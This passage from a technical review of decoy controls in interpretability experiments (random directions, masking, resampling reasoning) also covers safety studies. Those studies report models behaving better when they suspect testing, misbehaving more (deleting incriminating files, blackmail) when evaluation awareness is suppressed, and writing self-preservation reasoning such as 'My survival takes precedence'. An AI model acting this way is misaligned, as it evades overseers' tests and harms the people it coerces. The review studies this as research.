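Large disturbances might compound regardless of what they contain, so this result needs a decoy as well. Shuffling each block's change separately makes the comparison unfair, because it destroys any alignment between the changes. Two changes of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, but only to about 1.4 if they are at right angles. Kousar and Zia therefore also used one shared shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the alignment.

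| Blocks removed from MambaVision-T | Ablation (points) | Separate shuffles | Shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

Even against the stricter decoy, the content effect was 2.10 points for the Mamba group and 12.77 points for the attention group. With shared shuffles, the joint damage in the three models was only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of the single effects.

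Kousar and Zia tested the four pairs of attention blocks that compounded most strongly. With separate shuffles, the decoys hardly compounded, so all four pairs seemed to depend on content. With a shared shuffle, three of the four real pairs compounded no more than their decoys, which reversed the conclusion for those three.

Kousar and Zia interpret the group result as compensation between blocks, but accuracy losses can compound without it. Suppose the right category leads by 3 units and each of six blocks contributes 1 of them. Removing all six then changes the answer even though removing any one does not, without any block making up for another. The decoys also have to erase the lead to change an answer, which controls for this effect, but only in part. A measurement that doesn't involve accuracy gives some further support. After the last block, the real group ablations had moved the residual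 stream by 37% and 47% of its length, compared with 25% and 29% for the shared decoys. But unlike McGrath and colleagues, Kousar and Zia did not measure whether the surviving blocks changed their contributions.

### What a null result from one ablation supports

A small effect from removing one block is evidence only that the network can do without it on these inputs while the other blocks remain in place. The removed block may still perform a function that other blocks can also perform.

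Kousar and Zia ran into the same problem when they tested whether the Mamba blocks use their input-dependent settings. Freezing the settings at their average values in all six blocks lowered performance by 1.14 points, but freezing them in one block lowered it by at most 0.23 points, which on its own would suggest that the model barely uses them. Even when the frozen settings in the six blocks could still vary with position in the image, the drop was 0.79 points, about a fifth of the drop from removing the six blocks. To confirm that their code disabled the mechanism, they also ran a positive control of the kind that the Geneformer study lacked. In a small Mamba language model that had to repeat a random sequence, freezing all the settings lowered copying accuracy from 19% to zero.

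Testing every possible group would be impractical, but a researcher who already knows one important set of components can look for its backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each remaining head's effect twice, once with the known set intact and once with it removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. The paper applies this method to the three heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the right name. Removing those three changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

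The ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. Gong and colleagues then repeated the search after removing 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the real set in depth, damage caused and size of the change in the model's output. The AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is strong evidence that these backups matter more because particular heads are missing, and that an equally severe disturbance elsewhere doesn't have the same effect.

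*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found similar compounding in other language models. It used the weights to identify a larger community of heads around five induction heads. Even under mean ablation, removing the whole community reduced the model's ability to continue repeated text far more than expected from the losses when its parts were removed separately.

The effects of removing components one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. *Accordion* (2026) studied a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by 8.07. In all four sets of adjacent layers, the increase from joint removal was 15–33% of the sum of the separate increases. For layers spaced further apart,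 it was 96–103%.

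## Removing one concept's direction compared with removing another's

Besides ablating heads, neurons, features or whole blocks, a researcher can delete a single direction from the residual stream and leave every component running. The method assumes that a network can represent a concept, such as "this text is in French", by how far its internal state extends along one direction.

Let h be the state at one token and v̂ a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. The dot product h·v̂ (multiply the matching entries and add the results) measures how far h extends along v̂. Projection subtracts exactly that part:

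h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

If h is (5, 0) and v̂ is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v̂ is 3. Projection subtracts 3v̂ = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with v̂ is zero. A later layer that reads the state only along v̂ receives zero, whatever the input was.

How far projection moves a state depends on the state as well as the direction. In this example, projection moves the state by 3 units. Projecting out the decoy direction (0, 1) would not move it, because h has no component along that direction.

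### Amnesic probing

Researchers often find a concept's direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a state. The vector of weights serves as the direction. An accurate probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing the information and measuring how much worse the network performs.

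The researchers worked with the language model BERT, whose states have 768 numbers per token. They trained a probe to predict a property from the state that BERT converts into a word prediction, projected out the probe's directions, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removed one direction per label, so 18 rounds with 41 grammatical relations removed 738 directions. Without the intervention, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, since the words were visible in its input.

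The researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a decoy. A second control tested selectivity, because the probes' directions might also encode properties that merely correlate with the one under study. For this control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model, retrained the layers that follow the intervention, and checked whether performance recovered.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
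|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 90% (13%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92% (32%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowers it by 82. The difference is only about 5 points, compared with 44 for fine-grained parts of speech, though without decoys grammatical relations would look the most important. Giving back the labels restored accuracy to 93% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations had deleted other information too. Even a full recovery wouldn't show that nothing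 else was lost, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may use the labels to make up for other damage.

When words were masked in BERT's input, as they are in its training, removing the directions for grammatical relations lowered accuracy from 57% to 4.7%. Removing random directions also lowered it to 4.7%. The procedure had counted 820 directions to remove in a 768-dimensional space, so both removals erased the whole hidden state, and the comparison couldn't show whether the grammatical directions mattered more than random ones.

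In the paper's best-known result, probes could read phrase boundaries well when the words were visible, yet removing the boundaries did no harm. A network therefore does not necessarily go on to use the information that a probe can read from its state. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this intervention did not change.

### A false premise in Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) applied projection to single words. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a language model trained mainly on equal amounts of Italian and English text. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five Italian prompts that framed the same falsehood differently. One prompt asks how many people live in London, the capital of France.

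The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 25 of those cases, the right word (such as "Paris") was still among the ten most prominent words that the researchers could read from the states in layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32. They called these correct answers suppressed.

To read the states, they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in an early state would affect the final word scores. It also supplies a direction for each word t:

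v = JᵀW[t]

Here W[t] is the vector that the model compares with its final state to score word t. J estimates how changes at the earlier layer affect the final state, so multiplying W[t] by Jᵀ gives the corresponding vector at that earlier layer.

For each suppressed prompt, Davide and Collovà projected out the false word's direction at every token in all 11 layers while the model generated a new answer. They repeated this with three decoy directions.

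| Direction removed | Corrected | Partly corrected | Unchanged | Worse | Answers whose text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Random vector | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | – | – | – | 3 |
| True word | 0 | – | – | – | 12 |

Two people judged the answers in the first two rows without knowing which direction the researchers had removed. For the other rows, an automatic check that tends to overcount corrections found none. In the three worse cases, the model no longer answered a question it had previously answered wrongly but informatively.

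The random vector changed the wording of seven answers but corrected none, which shows that the corrections were not just caused by slightly disturbing generation. If the two interventions were equally likely to be the one that corrects an answer, an 11-to-0 split in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001.

However, this decoy does not match the real ablation in size. Davide and Collovà describe the random vector as having equal norm (length), but their procedure scales every direction to length 1 before projecting, so the equal norm has no effect. The size of the change is |h·v̂|, which is probably much larger for a false word that the prompt has just mentioned than for a random vector. A size-matched decoy would subtract a random vector whose length equals |h·v̂| for the false word, just as the shuffled disturbances in MambaVision matched the size of the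 change made by each ablation.

Removing an unrelated word's direction was meant to show whether removing any word's direction has this effect. It changed only three answers, fewer than the random vector did. A word unrelated to the prompt may barely be present in the state, leaving almost nothing to remove.

The true word's direction is certainly present, and removing it changed 12 answers. Davide and Collovà argue that this rules out the possibility that the real ablation worked only by disturbing the model more. But 12 is only about half of 22, and this decoy had almost no chance of producing a correction, because the model can hardly write "Paris" without the direction for "Paris". In their own check of the method, on 116 answers that already contained the right word, removing that word's direction eliminated it from 99, while removing a random direction eliminated it from 3. In one case,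 the model wrote that an Italian artist named "Italian painter" had painted the Mona Lisa.

A better decoy would be a word that is active in the state but whose removal leaves the right answer available. For the question about London, this could be "France" or a wrong capital that the lens ranks highly.

### How far 25 prompts can carry the claim

The decoy results still support the claim that removing the false word's direction brings back some right answers, since none of the decoys did. It is less clear that the false word had been suppressing the right one, because "Paris" may simply be the model's next choice when it can't write "London". Consistent with this, the plain output vector W[t] worked about as well as the version translated back through the layers. By the automatic count, the plain vector restored the right word in 12 answers and the translated version in 13.

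Banning the false word at the output, without changing any internal state, would help separate these explanations. The projection also acts on the prompt's tokens, so it may stop later tokens from picking up the false premise. If the projection corrected clearly more answers than the ban, that would be evidence that it does more than block a word.

The 25 prompts cover only 20 facts, so they are not 25 independent tests. Four of the 11 corrections concern the same fact, that the kidneys, not the liver, filter the blood. The ablation produced at least one correction for 8 of the 20 facts, and the random vector produced none. A split of 8 to 0 has a p-value of about 0.008, so the difference remains convincing.

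The result is harder to generalise. Eighteen of the prompts presuppose the falsehood in a question about something else, and Davide and Collovà limit their causal claim to presupposed falsehoods. They also tested only one model and ran the random decoy with a single seed.

They also tried removing the direction found by a linear probe trained on 640 prompts to distinguish true premises from false ones. This changed three answers and corrected none. Like Elazar and colleagues, they conclude that information can be readable without controlling the output. Their evidence is weaker, though, because the probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 but only about 61% accurate in the later layers where they removed its direction, and chance is 50%. They also removed only one direction, whereas amnesic probing keeps removing directions until new probes fail.

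### Why a random vector is an easy decoy

In a space with n dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle, is typically about 1/√n in size. Minerva's states have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine is typically about 1/64. Projecting out one random direction therefore typically moves a state by less than 2% of its length and barely affects any particular concept the network represents. The random control in amnesic probing was much harder to beat because it removed up to 738 of 768 directions.

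Matching the length does equalise the disturbance in steering, where the researcher adds a vector instead of projecting one out. Srivastav did this with the small language model Qwen 3.5-2B in *Steering the Language Axis* (August 2026). To get the steering vector, Srivastav found the main directions along which the model's states varied across English and Chinese sentences, then chose the one that best separated the two languages. The decoys were random vectors scaled to the same length as the steering vector.

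When Srivastav steered English prompts along the language axis towards Chinese at layer 18, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% under random vectors of equal length. On Chinese prompts, steering towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors left it at 86.6%. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the language axis's effect.

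But with 2,048 dimensions, only about 2% of a random vector's length typically lies along the language axis. A random vector is also unlikely to produce one particular kind of output, like the all-zero patch in the rhyming experiment. The English–Spanish axis, which Srivastav computed for the same model, would be a harder decoy. Adding it at the same length would test whether the English–Chinese axis moves the model toward Chinese in particular or mainly away from English.

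In the late layers of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, random vectors caused some drift between languages. This matters for Srivastav's removal experiments because he describes random decoys only for steering. Setting the language component to its average at Qwen's last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, but steering at that layer often made the text collapse into repetition. Removing a different direction there would show how much of the drop comes from the layer being easy to disrupt.

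### Suppressing evaluation awareness

AI companies have used similar comparisons in safety tests. A model may behave well in a test partly because it recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* described an attempt to suppress this awareness and see whether the model behaved worse.

The test used 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. In over 80% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. The researchers then steered it away from 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario"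 and "The following is a real scenario".

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also increased misbehaviour, to at most 8–9% of scenarios, although for most directions the rate was 1–5% or zero. Suppressing ten random features as decoys reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour.

Random features are a better decoy than random vectors because the model's states actually vary along them, and here removing them visibly affected the output. But with only ten decoys, the counting formula Huang used can't give a p-value below 0.09 for any one direction. The random features matched the other features in length, but the researchers did not standardise the lengths of the four prompt-difference vectors, so a larger effect from one of those vectors could partly reflect a larger disturbance.

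Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, though the prompts and feature labels don't mention good or bad conduct. In one example, the model deleted the files without discussing the decision, and the researchers thought steering might have damaged its reasoning. The random features make general damage a less likely explanation for the overall result, but they don't rule it out for a particular direction.

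Random directions were more disruptive in some later tests. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, suppressing some evaluation-awareness directions slightly increased blackmail in a test scenario, while suppressing random features did not. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving users, suppressing several of the evaluation-awareness directions worsened the scores, but suppressing others improved them. Random directions sometimes caused changes of similar size, so the researchers concluded only that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these two tests.

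A closer decoy is a direction built by the same procedure from a pair of prompts about an unrelated subject. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried this on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Directions from unrelated pairs, including one about where a book was placed, changed the rate of blackmail as much as directions meant to suppress evaluation awareness. The change in GLM-5's behaviour therefore can't be attributed to evaluation awareness in particular. This doesn't overturn the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a different model. But the four prompt-difference vectors used on that model need the same test, because the random features differed from them in both length and construction.

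## Blocking attention compared with matched blocks and with deleting the text

Attention masking limits which positions a token can attend to, whereas the experiments so far changed the outputs of parts of a network. Geva and colleagues used masking to trace how facts about a subject reach the last token. Blocking attention to some positions also increases attention to the rest, so a mask can have an effect even if the blocked text held nothing relevant.

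### How masking redistributes attention

The softmax function turns an attention head's score s(j) for each readable token j into a weight:

weight of j = exp(s(j)) / sum of exp(s(k)) over all readable tokens k

Masking sets a token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the token's attention weight becomes zero. If its weight was w before masking, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w).

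Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the first token of the text, 0.3 to the target and 0.2 to everything else:

| | First token | Target | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Target masked | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| First token masked | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Masking the target raises the head's attention weights on the remaining tokens by 43%, and masking the first token doubles the weights on the others. The researcher could instead set the target's weight to zero after the softmax. That leaves the other weights at 0.5 and 0.2, but the weights then add up to only 0.7, which never happens in an ordinary run.

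### Attention sinks

The first token matters because many heads give most of their attention to it, although it usually carries almost no information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token contains anything useful to that head.

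*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and output zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put much weight on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, it would have to discard what those tokens contain, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. A one-layer model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Attention whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve the same task without a sink. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

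Masking a sink can make such a head active. Suppose the start token has an attention weight of 0.98 and contributes nothing, while two other tokens have weights of 0.01 each and values of (10, 0) and (0, 10). The head normally writes (0.1, 0.1). With the start token masked, the other weights rise to 0.5 each and the head writes (5, 5), fifty times as much. The model's output would probably change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the start token had held important information.

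Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, applied Geva and colleagues' method to Mamba language models. In these models, the equivalent of attention weights need not add up to 1, so setting one to zero doesn't raise the others. On 672 facts that all the models knew, GPT-2 depended markedly on the first token, while the Mamba models did not. But blocking the route from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the right answer's probability in both kinds of model. This is some evidence that the original finding about subjects is not a side effect of redistributed attention, although the two kinds of model may recall facts differently.

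In a transformer, a decoy can control for redistribution if it removes as much attention as the target does. For a target with a weight of 0.3, the researcher would mask other tokens whose weights add up to 0.3, which raises the remaining weights by the same factor as masking the target. This is impossible for a sink with a weight of 0.98, because the other tokens' weights add up to only 0.02.

### Equal numbers of tokens or equal numbers of pairs

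A decoy can mask as many tokens as the real mask but remove far less attention. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) shows this in small eight-layer language models that receive each token's paragraph number as part of its position. Xiang trained them on Wikipedia articles, web pages and Python code, where a block between blank lines counted as a paragraph.

Tokens in different paragraphs attended to each other less than tokens equally far apart in the same paragraph. Xiang measured the difference in log attention and fitted a curve of how it changes with the number of paragraphs between the tokens. The lowest point of the curve for Wikipedia was −0.481, or about 62% of the attention within a paragraph. Models trained with random paragraph labels also showed a reduction. The reduction with real paragraphs was clearly larger for Wikipedia and code, but not for web pages.

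Xiang then asked whether a few "hub" tokens cause the reduction. For each item in the vocabulary, Xiang added up its contributions over all pairs of tokens in different paragraphs, and called the top 5% hubs. The test masked attention to the hubs from other paragraphs and measured the reduction again, alongside three decoys:

| Tokens masked | Wikipedia | Web pages | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
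| None | −0.481 | −0.305 | −0.772 |
| Hubs | −0.001 | +0.079 | −0.106 |
| The 5% most frequent tokens | −0.008 | +0.076 | −0.111 |
| Random tokens, same number as the hubs | −0.468 | −0.296 | −0.762 |
| Random tokens, same number of pairs removed | −0.090 | +0.034 | −0.219 |

The count-matched decoy blocks far fewer pairs than the hub mask, so on its own it would make the hubs look almost solely responsible. In Wikipedia, masking the hubs removed 99% of the reduction, while masking the same number of random vocabulary items removed 3%. The hubs are mostly words like "the", "and" and "of", or whitespace and punctuation in code, because adding up contributions over every occurrence favours common tokens. Random vocabulary items occur much less often.

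A random mask that removed as many pairs as the hub mask eliminated 81% of the reduction in Wikipedia, 72% in code and 111% in web pages. The hub mask eliminated only 14 to 18 percentage points more. The frequency-matched decoy gave nearly the same results as the hubs, probably because it consists largely of the same tokens. It therefore can't show whether anything besides frequency makes hubs special.

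Redistribution may explain why removing pairs has such a large effect. Most of the text that a token near the start of a paragraph can attend to is in earlier paragraphs, so masking other paragraphs removes more of its attention than that of a token near the end. Suppose 0.8 of the early token's attention goes to other paragraphs, compared with 0.2 of the late token's. Masking half of that attention multiplies the early token's remaining weights by 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 and the late token's by 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11. At any given distance, early tokens are more common in pairs that cross a paragraph boundary than in pairs that don't. In the extreme case where crossing pairs involve only the early token and other pairs only the late one, the measured difference rises by log(1.67/1.11) ≈ 0.41 without any change in attention scores.

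By the same arithmetic, each further pair removed should matter more than the last. Masking a quarter of the attention to other paragraphs instead of half would raise the difference by only 0.17. Xiang found this accelerating pattern when masking random sets of increasing size. In web pages, the random mask eventually reversed the sign, making attention between paragraphs look stronger than attention within them. Xiang treats the reversal as an artefact of masking because no unmasked model showed it.

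The remaining 14 to 18 points are harder to interpret because the decoy matches the number of pairs removed rather than the amount of attention, to which Xiang attributes most of the effect. If hubs receive more attention per pair than other tokens, some of the remainder is also due to the amount removed. Xiang describes the pair-matched set as free of hubs, yet reports that hubs appear among its removed pairs at their usual rate, which would make it an imperfect control.

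For Wikipedia, the interval for masking hubs was −0.044 to 0.039. The decoy, which masked an equal volume of random tokens, scored −0.090, outside that interval. Xiang concludes that the two can't be distinguished because the hub interval includes zero, but the hub result should be compared with the decoy's value instead of zero. Xiang calls the analysis exploratory, and each random condition uses three draws.

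### Masking a passage and deleting it

A researcher can mask a passage or delete it from the input to find out what it contributes. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, tried both on the same texts and got opposite answers to their main question.

They wanted to know whether two premises together predict a claim better than the more useful premise does alone. From student essays, they took 325 claims that each had exactly two supporting premises. They used the language model Llama 3.2-3B to estimate how much information each premise gives about the claim:

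I(premise) = log p(claim given the premise) − log p(claim given neither premise)

They express this in bits per token of the claim. They call the extra information from combining the premises synergy. With the definition of overlap they chose, it simplifies to

synergy = I(both premises) − the larger of I(first premise) and I(second premise)

| Average (bits per token) | Unused premises deleted | Unused premises masked |
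|---|---|---|
| First premise | 0.836 | 6.680 |
| Second premise | 0.819 | 6.506 |
| Both premises | 1.343 | 6.741 |
| Synergy | +0.321 | −0.088 |

Goodall and colleagues put the inflation from masking at 5.5 to 5.9 bits per token, although the averages above imply 5.4 to 5.8. The inflation did not cancel out of the synergy because it was about 0.41 bits smaller for both premises together than for the better single premise. This difference lowered the synergy from +0.32 to −0.09. The sign changed for 59% of the claims. Had they used masking alone, they would have reported that the premises do not complement each other.

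They attribute the inflation to the claim's position. Deleting the premises moves the claim to the start of the text, while masking them leaves it in its later position. All the estimates are gains over the same baseline, the claim's probability with neither premise, so if masking makes that baseline too low, every estimate rises by about the same amount. An inflation of 5.8 bits would mean that the model assigns each token of the claim roughly a fiftieth of the probability with the premises masked that it does with them deleted.

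Position alone seems unlikely to explain so large an effect, since the two premises together average only about 220 characters. Llama also computes attention from the distances between tokens, and those distances stay the same within a claim when the whole claim moves later. Another possible explanation is that the mask hid the first token along with the premises, so the claim lost its attention sink. Masking the premises but leaving a start token visible would test this.

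Deletion works well here because the premises are separate texts. In a conversation, later messages respond to earlier ones. Deleting one person's messages would shift the position of everything after them and change how the model represents the replies. The result would mix that person's direct influence with these other changes. Goodall and colleagues therefore used masking for conversations, blocking attention only from the message they were predicting to the other speaker's recent messages, and compared runs of equal length. This measures only direct influence, because the model can still read other messages that may repeat or reflect the hidden ones.

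Matching blocks by length doesn't rule out an attention-sink effect. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, masking the persuader's messages raised the loss by 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 for masking the other person's. If persuaders usually spoke first, masking their messages also hid the beginning of the text from the early replies. That can't explain the whole gap, since Goodall and colleagues report that the asymmetry persisted throughout the conversations. Keeping the first message visible in both runs would show how much of the gap comes from hiding the beginning.

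### Irrelevant text of the same length

Replacing a passage with irrelevant text of the same length avoids the problem of position. The replacement is meant as a content-matched decoy, but it is difficult to change only the relevant information in a text.

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) used such filler during training. Each of 60 systems made four successive calls to a small language model. The first call received a starting number, the other three each received one arithmetic step, and each call passed a set of numbers to the next. In one problem, the steps turn 2 into 16, then 1, then 15. Marincat asked whether the systems learn better if each call can read only its own step.

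In the masked condition, all 12 systems scored at least 70% on two-step and three-step problems that combined familiar operations in new ways, but none of the 12 did when every call could read all the steps. A mask removes the relevant content of the other steps and also the exposure to any other text, so Marincat trained 12 more systems in which filler replaced the other steps and each call could read all the text, and seven of these succeeded.

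This suggests that being able to read the other steps' content causes much of the harm, because the systems had the same access to text as those that all failed. Filler recovered an average of 58% of the masking advantage on two-step problems and 41% on three-step ones. But the interval for the three-step gain included zero, and for three of the six sets of starting weights, changing only the order of the training data changed the type of outcome. The comparison was inconclusive by the criteria Marincat fixed in advance.

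Marincat also explains why the filler does not isolate content. The filler uses different words from real instructions, so a call could learn to ignore anything that looks like filler and identify its own step as the only genuine one. The filler is also as long as the text it replaces, and that length may give a clue about the hidden operation. Real instructions from another problem would look right but carry false information, and resample ablation has the same difficulty with activations.

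Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, used a similar decoy for images. They asked three vision-language models questions about one image and added up to five irrelevant ones. Adding five real images lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, while adding five black images of the same dimensions, which produce the same number of tokens in the same positions, lowered it by 3.2. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from what the images showed. Like filler, a black image is easy to recognise as empty, so a meaningless picture, such as an unrelated photograph with its patches shuffled, would be a stricter comparison.

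### Blocking other routes in the same layers

The decoy can also be another attention route in the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used this control on Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description. The model computes each option's score at a marker token placed before that option.

The description is supposed to define the option. To test whether the model relies on the name instead, the researchers moved each name to the next option's description. On a sample of 320 such questions, their further-trained version of Laya chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 66.9% of the time. When they blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17, that rate fell to 16.2%.

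They chose the layers using two kinds of question and checked the result on two other kinds. The table shows how often the model followed the name or the description on those other two kinds. It also shows the model's accuracy on all 320 questions with the names in their original places.

| Route blocked in layers 14 to 17 | Followed the name | Followed the description | Accuracy, original names |
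|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name | 19.4% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's description | 90.6% | 3.8% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the text | 76.2% | 21.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the question | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the other options | 71.9% | 25.0% | 90.3% |
| Name to its description | 76.9% | 20.6% | 89.7% |

The description is the closest decoy, since it belongs to the same option and is next to the name. Blocking it had the opposite effect. No control route changed the overall rate by more than 5.9 points in any group of layers tested. The real mask also made the model choose the right description far more often, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to do.

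Khan and colleagues did not match the routes on the amount of attention they carry. In the middle layers, about 27% of the markers' attention goes to the question. An average of 12% goes to the option's name, even in the layers where that figure is highest. Blocking the question therefore removes more attention and raises the remaining weights more, yet it changed almost nothing, so this redistribution of attention can't explain the result for names.

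Their data also show that attention is of limited use for choosing decoys. Across groups of four layers, attention to names correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking it, although the groups overlap. Across the 448 individual heads, attention to names correlated at 0.01 with the effect of ablating the head. Decoys that match a head's attention control for redistribution, but the model may still depend on them far more or less than on the target.

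After training on examples with randomised or shifted names, Laya followed the name in only about 11% of cases. Blocking the descriptions raised this to 56–58%. The training therefore seems to have left the route from the names in place and strengthened a competing one. The evidence comes from a single kind of model and synthetic questions.

Huynh and colleagues also compared the effects of blocking different routes within the same layers, 9 to 17. They used questions that the model Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly with one image but incorrectly with five irrelevant ones added. To measure damage, they applied each block to questions the model had answered correctly both with and without the extra images.

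| Route blocked | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images to everything | 56% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to text | 47% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to the final token only | 3% | 2% |
| All earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the route to the text repaired nearly as many answers as blocking everything from the irrelevant images, which supports the claim that much of the interference passes through the text tokens. The last row is a weaker comparison because masking everything before an image removes far more than its links to other images, including any attention sink at the start of the prompt. Some of the damage may come from losing those other links, so the result provides little evidence about whether images interfere with each other directly. A fairer test would block only the links between images and leave the start of the prompt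 visible.

### Editing and resampling written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher can also intervene on the reasoning by changing a sentence and letting the model continue. In the experiments above, an unnatural intervention tended to exaggerate the effect, but an unnatural change to written reasoning can hide an effect, because the model may ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit.

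Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in invented scenarios where models sometimes choose to blackmail someone or leak private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or mentions of other options. The sentences came from four sources:

- the researchers themselves
- another model's reasoning
- the same model's reasoning in a different run
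- new continuations that the model generated at that point, from which the researchers kept those with the intended meaning

Macar and colleagues call the last method resampling. It changed behaviour much more than the other methods, whose effects were mostly close to zero, and for some kinds of sentence it eliminated blackmail. Sentences from the same model's other runs are the most informative decoy, because they have the right style and roughly the right meaning but were written for a different context. Their effects were also small, so how well a sentence fits the preceding text seems to matter.

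The immediate effects on the reasoning differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan shifted after 67.4% of resampled sentences and 62.0 to 64.7% of the others. Resampled sentences had no visible effect in 11.4% of cases, compared with 24.5 to 27.6% for the others. In the leaking scenario, plans shifted after 87.4% of resampled sentences and 70.5 to 78.5% of the others. Resampled sentences may also be more specific about the situation than imported ones, so part of their advantage may come from their content rather than how natural they are. The researchers matched sentences on meaning alone, using an automatic similarity score, which doesn't rule this out.

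Deleting a sentence has a further problem, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and counted how many attempts this took. They then compared the model's decisions with and without the idea:

importance = KL(decisions when the idea never appears, decisions when the sentence is present)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The researchers applied this to four models. For each model, they used 20 examples of reasoning that ended in blackmail, with 100 new continuations per sentence.

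Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. In a simpler test, where the researchers replaced a sentence once and allowed the idea to return, all categories had looked about equally important.

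This is good evidence that the written statements about survival do little to cause the blackmail. It doesn't show that the model has no survival motive, since a motive could influence the decision without appearing in the text. The measure keeps only the continuations in which an idea never returns. If the idea usually returns, these continuations are unusual and may differ from the original reasoning in other ways that affect the decision. This is a greater concern for the planning sentences, which were hard to remove, than for the statements about survival. Applying the same filter to an equally persistent idea with no bearing on blackmail would show how much of the planning sentences' measured importance comes from the selection.

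## Moving a head's state into another prompt

A researcher can copy a head's state from one prompt into another and check whether the behaviour transfers too. This tests a stronger claim than ablation does. If a head stores the instruction to add, copying its state from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, ran this test on heads that had already passed the usual checks, and none of them transferred the computation.

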